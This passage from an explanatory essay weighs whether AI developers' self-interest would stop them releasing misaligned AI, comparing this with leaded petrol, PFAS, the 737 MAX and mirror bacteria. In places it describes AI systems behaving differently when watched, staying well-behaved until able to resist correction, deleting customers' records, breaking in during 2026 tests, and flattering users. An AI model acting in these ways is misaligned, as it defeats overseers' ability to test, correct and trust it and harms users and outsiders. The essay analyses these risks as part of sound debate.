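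Some developers think that the benefits justify the risk. Amodei expects AI to help cure most major diseases within 5–10 years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. A developer who thinks this way expects the gain from going ahead to go largely to other people, and so is less selfish than the no-incentive argument implies but no more likely to stop. The expected benefits are a stronger reason to build AI than to build it at the current speed, though more people would die during a delay if Amodei is right about the cures.

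A few people don't think the end of humanity would obviously be a loss. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has asked whether it would be "so bad" if humans were not the final form of intelligent life. Most developers show little sign of agreeing with him.

### Whether the warnings are marketing

If the warnings are only marketing, the companies' behaviour isn't evidence against LeCun's prediction that builders would stop once they saw a danger. Builders who were only pretending to see one would have no reason to stop.

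The blogger Scott Alexander makes a strong case that the warnings are sincere. He points out that many people with no product to sell are just as worried, citing a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of control at 10% or more. Daniel Kokotajlo risked $2 million of shares when he left OpenAI in 2024 by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise it. Amodei was also giving warnings before his company existed. Alexander notes that LeCun, who is not worried, runs a $3 billion AI company.

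This evidence makes it very hard to believe that companies invented the warnings to sell software, though it doesn't show that the warnings are correct. The timing of Hubinger's post also counts against a sales motive, since it came weeks before Anthropic hoped to sell shares to the public, and many people saw it as a communications blunder.

Even so, a sincere warning can help a company. Dave Karpf, a critic of the technology industry, accepts that its insiders believe their warnings. But Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, argues that the warnings work as advertising, because a product that might end the world sounds very powerful. He also thinks many of the insiders belong to a close-knit community whose members have talked one another into extreme beliefs. That may be true of some people at the companies, but it is a less convincing explanation for the results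 of a survey of academics.

Karpf is more persuasive about promises, which he expects executives to abandon "as soon as those promises become inconvenient". Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause fits this prediction, but its six-week delay does not. Karpf (2026), *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry regulate itself when Anthropic, the company calling for a slower pace, is winning the race. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, similarly suspects the leading companies of wanting rules that would protect their position. The investor Gavin Baker thought that Amodei was surely sincere and that his proposals would be good for his business. Both can be true, so a hidden motive for the proposed rules would not show that the fear was fake.

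### How rivals weaken the fear of extinction

People who put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more are still building AI, even though the fear of dying with everyone else should make AI executives unusually careful. Stopping alone would not make them much safer if a rival carried on. Because the premise about rivals fails, the premise about developers suffering the harm themselves is weaker too.

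LeCun could reply that the developers have not yet reached the point at which he expects them to stop. Amodei believes that it is possible to build AI safely, and writes that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop", which is almost what LeCun predicts. But a company that stops only if it becomes convinced that safety is impossible can continue for a long time without knowing how to make its systems safe. A bridge engineer has to show that the design will hold before anyone drives across it. If Hubinger is right that Anthropic has no plan for controlling superintelligence, Anthropic could not meet that standard today.

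Some individuals did stop. Coxon and Kokotajlo left their companies, much as LeCun would expect of engineers who had come to think their work was too dangerous, but the companies carried on without them.

Competition doesn't rule out all restraint, since companies have sometimes held back without waiting for a rival to do the same, as Anthropic did with its six-week delay. But so far these delays have lasted only weeks or months, and the companies have kept their competitive positions. Amodei calls a complete stop "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build AI first. He also rejects the idea that the threat of lawsuits is enough to keep AI safe, and wants Congress to pass a law that would limit how fast his own company can proceed.

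## How far the past cases can be applied to misaligned AI

Nobody in the historical cases wanted the harm that followed. How long it lasted depended less on what the makers knew than on whether other people could trace the harm to its source and make them stop. But most of these cases are well known because something went wrong, so they are a poor guide to how often self-interest fails. AI also differs from all of them, and some of the differences strengthen the no-incentive argument while others weaken it.

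### The cases compared

| Case | What the maker believed at launch | Who bore the harm | How soon and how traceably it showed | What the maker gained by continuing | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol | Streets would contain too little lead to matter | Plant workers, then the public, especially children | Quickly in workers; over decades, and almost untraceably, in the public | Profits in the billions by the 1950s | A law aimed at other pollutants, then limits on lead and a ban |
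| CFCs | They were safe, for good reasons | Potentially everyone, through a thinner ozone layer | After 44 years, when two chemists worked out the mechanism | Sales for fridges, foam and spray cans | A treaty, once substitutes promised better profits |
| PFAS | They were inert | Workers, neighbours and much of the population | Inside the companies from 1961; to outsiders mainly after a lawsuit in the late 1990s | About $1 billion a year in sales at DuPont | Withdrawals from 2000, later under pressure from thousands of lawsuits |
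| Comet airliner | Tests had shown it was safe | Passengers and crew | Within two years; the crashes were obvious but the cause was not | A lead of several years over rivals | The government withdrew its certificate |
| American nuclear power | A disaster was possible but very unlikely | At Three Mile Island, mainly the owner | At once, and easily traced | A new market, once Congress had capped liability | High costs and weak demand, made worse by fear |
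| Project Orion | Fallout would kill some people | Nobody, because it never flew | It never flew | Little | A test-ban treaty and the lack of a sponsor |
| Therac-25 | An overdose was impossible | Six patients | Immediately, though the cause took ten months to find | A delay in paying for a redesign | Regulators stopped routine use |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Pilots would cope if the software failed | 346 passengers and crew | At once, and Boeing soon suspected the cause | About $2 billion in profit between the crashes | Governments grounded it until Boeing changed the software |
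| Mortgage securities | Top-rated bonds were almost riskless | Borrowers, workers, taxpayers and the banks | Within a few years, hidden at first by good ratings | Fees and bonuses | Investors stopped buying |
| Facebook's ranking | It would improve users' well-being | Users, and perhaps public debate | Warnings came within months, but researchers still dispute the harm | More engagement, and so more advertising | It continues, with some changes |

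All these makers except the Orion team at first thought serious harm was impossible or unlikely. Finding out otherwise often had little effect on what they did. DuPont, for example, had clear warnings about PFAS by 1970 and carried on for decades.

Sudden, visible harm brought a much faster response. Airlines flew the 737 MAX for less than five months after its first crash, whereas leaded petrol stayed on sale in the United States for more than sixty years after scientists first objected to it.

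Customers helped to drive CFCs out of American spray cans, and investors eventually stopped buying subprime securities. But governments had to deal with leaded petrol, the remaining uses of CFCs, the Comet, the Therac-25 and the 737 MAX.

### What a list of failures can't show

One counterexample refutes the claim that nobody builds a harmful product without meaning to, but even ten don't show how often it happens. That depends on how many products as risky as these ten makers considered. If they had considered 20, self-interest would have failed to prevent harm half the time. If they had considered 10,000, it would have failed once in a thousand.

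The successes are hard to count because they leave little trace. When a drug company drops a compound because it damages rats' livers, newspapers don't report on the patients it would have poisoned.

The ten cases are also weaker evidence than they seem. DuPont made the lead additive, CFCs and PFAS, and Thomas Midgley helped develop the first two. Most of the other companies were also American. Cases from other firms or legal systems might have shown a different pattern.

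The historical record is also biased in the other direction, toward making technology look safe, because no historian could write about a technology that had killed everyone. The absence of such a case is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems. It is still some evidence, because people would have survived near misses to describe them.

A defender of the no-incentive argument can weaken the claim from "never" to "rarely", which would be good enough for most products. But the philosopher Huw Price argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. For AI that might threaten our species, he suggests commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident in 10 million flights as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk.

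"Rarely" would fall far short of that standard. Suppose self-interest stops developers from building 99 of every 100 AI systems that would cause a catastrophe. If developers independently consider building 100 such systems, the chance that at least one is built is 63%. If self-interest stops 9,999 in 10,000, the chance is still about 1%.

Price's principle seems right, but precautions cost money and sometimes lives. It therefore matters how often warnings turn out to be wrong.

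### How often warnings are false alarms

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* is a two-volume collection of cases, most of them about authorities that failed to act on a warning. The 2001 editors knew the selection was one-sided and asked industry representatives for examples of precautions that had proved unnecessary, but received none they considered suitable.

For the 2013 volume, Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, searched for such examples themselves. They collected 88 alleged false alarms, mostly from books by critics of regulation. They counted a false alarm as genuine only if regulators had acted on it and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67% or more, that the suspected danger was not real. They sorted the 88 cases as follows:

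| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 |
| The evidence was still uncertain or disputed | 32 |
| Regulators had taken no action | 11 |
| Critics had defined the risk too narrowly | 7 |
| Reducing one risk would have increased another | 6 |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 |

The four genuine false alarms were a swine flu vaccination campaign, warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, restrictions on irradiated food, and extra planting of maize to make up for a crop disease that did much less damage than officials expected.

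False alarms made up four of the 88 cases, or less than 5%, but that doesn't mean 95% of warnings are right. Of the 32 cases with a clear verdict of real or false, one in eight was false. If all 32 undecided warnings also proved false, the share would rise to 36 out of 64, or 56%. The four also exclude alarms that regulators rightly ignored, such as the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism.

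Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases differently. For instance, they list the flavouring monosodium glutamate as a real risk, although American regulators consider it generally safe. But the critics had made worse mistakes, such as listing damage to the ozone layer as a false alarm.

The study measures how often regulators overreact, which is different from how often makers' self-interest fails. Still, many of the supposed scares involved real dangers, which is a reason to be wary when somebody dismisses a warning about AI as just another scare.

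The swine flu campaign shows that precautions can also do harm. In 1976 the American government vaccinated 40 million people against an epidemic that never came. It suspended the campaign after doctors reported 107 cases of a rare nerve disease, six of them fatal. The disease was more common among vaccinated people. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine but storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic.

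### Technologies that people gave up

A fair count also needs cases in which people held back. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for situations in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but gave it up because of harm that would not have fallen directly on them. It has investigated three, which AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* describes:

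- **Geoengineering.** Cooling the planet artificially might bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year for $1–10 billion. Opposition from climate scientists and activists has prevented even small experiments.
- **Nuclear power.** Some countries have banned it or made it very expensive, at a cost of billions of dollars and thousands of lives a year.
- **Deliberately infecting volunteers to test vaccines.** Trials of this kind might have brought covid vaccines more than a month sooner, but medical ethics and review boards stood in the way.

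These cases suggest that people can resist a very valuable technology. They give little support to the no-incentive argument, because the project looks for cases of restraint that self-interest can't explain. Social norms and regulation held people back. The restraint was not always wise, since getting vaccines sooner would have saved many lives.

AI Impacts mainly doubts whether anyone could have captured the gains. A vaccine that arrived a month earlier would have been enormously valuable to the public but might have earned its maker little extra. AI companies can charge for what they build, so they face a stronger temptation. AI Impacts also found its cases by brainstorming and asking other people, so its list can't be used to estimate a rate either.

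Norms can also weaken quickly. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering research in 2006, the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold in two years. Norms may be harder to enforce for AI than for nuclear power, because a data centre training a dangerous model may look much like one updating a search engine.

### Mirror bacteria

The best recent example for LeCun comes from biology. Many molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but life mainly uses one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. Immune systems, viruses and other natural enemies might fail to stop it, so it could spread through people, crops and wildlife. Nobody has made one, but scientists might be able to in 10 to 30 years, according to *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (2026) from RAND, an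 American research organisation.

In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded nearly $4 million to researchers who hoped to build mirror cells, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* (2025). In December 2024 *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life*, by Adamala, Agashe and a large international group of colleagues, called for a halt to attempts to create mirror bacteria unless new evidence showed that they would be safe. Kate Adamala had previously worked towards mirror cells (Scientific American, *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*). By July 2026 no research group was known to be trying to make a mirror organism, according to BBC Science Focus' *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea* (2026).

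The case of mirror organisms is close to "we just stop". Scientists recognised a danger years before anyone could build one, and at least one of those working on them changed her mind. But the response was not especially quick, since scientists had first warned about mirror organisms in 1992.

They also gave up very little. Sebastian Oehm, who helped write the warnings and co-founded a company that works on mirror proteins, told BBC Science Focus that mirror bacteria are "not very useful, but very dangerous". Individual mirror molecules could make longer-lasting drugs, but chemists can produce them without making a living cell. The gain from a mirror bacterium, G in the inequality p × s × H > G, is therefore close to zero, and even a small chance of disaster is enough to deter people. AI developers can't separate the useful from the dangerous so easily, because the abilities that make an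 agent valuable also make it harder to control.

Even with so little to gain, restraint may not last. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, doubts that mirror bacteria would evade the immune system and thinks several common antibiotics would work against them. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) warns that people who reject the danger, or who want a weapon, may still try to create mirror life. Some of the scientists behind the 2024 warning wrote in Think Global Health that "scientific self-restraint is not enough" without lasting policies.

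Kalra and colleagues argue that governments must act before the first mirror organism exists, because containing it afterwards might be impossible. But scientists disagree about which research to allow. Some would allow a mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins, while others think building one would bring researchers too close to making mirror bacteria.

### Differences that favour the no-incentive argument

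Misaligned AI will often hurt the customer first. Leaded petrol gave drivers a smoother engine, and CFCs gave fridge owners a safer kitchen. But a company whose AI agent deletes its sales records gets nothing in return and will soon complain, so the maker has a much stronger reason to fix such faults than Ethyl had to remove lead. That reason disappears if the agent finishes the customer's work by harming somebody else.

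Developers can also withdraw software quickly. OpenAI replaced the flattering version of ChatGPT within days, whereas PFAS remain in people's blood years after manufacturers stopped making them. But a developer can withdraw a model quickly only while it runs the model on its own computers, because it can't get back copies that other people have downloaded.

People have discussed the dangers of AI for years, while hardly anyone in 1930 could have discussed what CFCs would do to the ozone layer. Early discussion seems to have helped with mirror bacteria, but it didn't help with leaded petrol, even though Alice Hamilton and Yandell Henderson gave accurate public warnings in 1925, two years after sales began.

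### Differences that count against it

CFCs and the Comet also passed their early tests, but neither could behave differently because somebody was watching, as a capable AI system might.

AI also spreads faster than most products. The 737 MAX fleet had reached only 387 aircraft by the second crash, whereas an AI company can send an update to hundreds of millions of people in a few days. Metal fatigue tends to break the most heavily used aircraft first, which gives engineers a chance to ground the rest, but the same trigger could make every copy of an AI model fail at once.

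Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor acknowledge part of this problem in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay. They write that if one company's agent controlled almost every consumer device, its misbehaviour could destroy data on a catastrophic scale, and the company's later bankruptcy would be little consolation. They consider this concentration of power a bigger problem than the accident itself, and want governments to prevent such concentration.

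Makers of cars and aircraft have also had more than a century to develop safety standards. In the early decades of the car, people did not consider safety the manufacturer's responsibility. AI developers have had only a few years to work out what users and courts will expect of them.

The biggest difference is that every past mistake left survivors who corrected it. Leaded petrol harmed a large part of the American population, but scientists could still measure the damage and legislators could still ban the fuel. If an AI system killed everyone or permanently took control, nobody could correct the mistake.

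### Which case each AI failure resembles

An AI product that visibly injures its own users most resembles the Comet or the Therac-25. The maker soon suffers too, and investigators have something to examine. History gives good reason to expect makers to fix such faults eventually, though probably after more than one accident.

A chatbot that flatters people is closer to Facebook's ranking system, because the company's figures can improve while the product gets worse.

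The 737 MAX is a better comparison than leaded petrol for the 2026 break-ins by AI agents. The break-ins harmed outsiders, as leaded petrol did, but in both the break-ins and the 737 MAX case the harm was sudden and traceable. Some staff at OpenAI and Boeing had also seen warning signs, but neither company stopped the test or product. If a developer found that its model was deceiving people and kept quiet about it, the closest case would be DuPont's handling of PFAS.

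Mortgage securities are the best guide to what could happen if many firms relied on AI models with the same hidden flaw. The rating agencies underestimated how likely loans across the country were to default at the same time. A company that uses three AI agents to check one another makes a similar mistake if all three acquired the same flaw in training.

If people gradually lost influence by handing more and more decisions to AI, the closest past cases would be leaded petrol and CFCs. Each purchase would do very little harm, and no customer could trace the loss of influence to a particular product.

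People who fear extinction from AI worry most about a system that behaves well until it is powerful enough to resist correction. The past cases are least informative about this failure, because none of them closely resembles it. The harm from CFCs took a long time to appear, and a test of the Comet gave misleading results, but neither CFCs nor the aircraft had goals. Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them, but only because engineers had programmed them to cheat.

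### Why the cases don't make catastrophe likely

Even if self-interest nearly always failed to stop dangerous products, an AI catastrophe could still be unlikely, because it would also require a system that has dangerous aims and can overcome every other defence. Suppose commercial pressure has a 90% chance of failing to stop a flawed system, a system it fails to stop has a 10% chance of having dangerous aims, and a system with such aims has a 5% chance of defeating the remaining defences. The overall risk is then 0.45%. If the last two probabilities are both 50%, the risk is 22.5%. The historical cases offer some evidence about the first probability, but almost none about the other two.

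Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero. They compare it with the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. That figure reflected how little they knew about the asteroid's path, and further measurements settled whether it would hit. Research might settle the question about AI too, but developers learn about powerful AI partly by building it, which may add to the danger in a way that measuring an asteroid does not.
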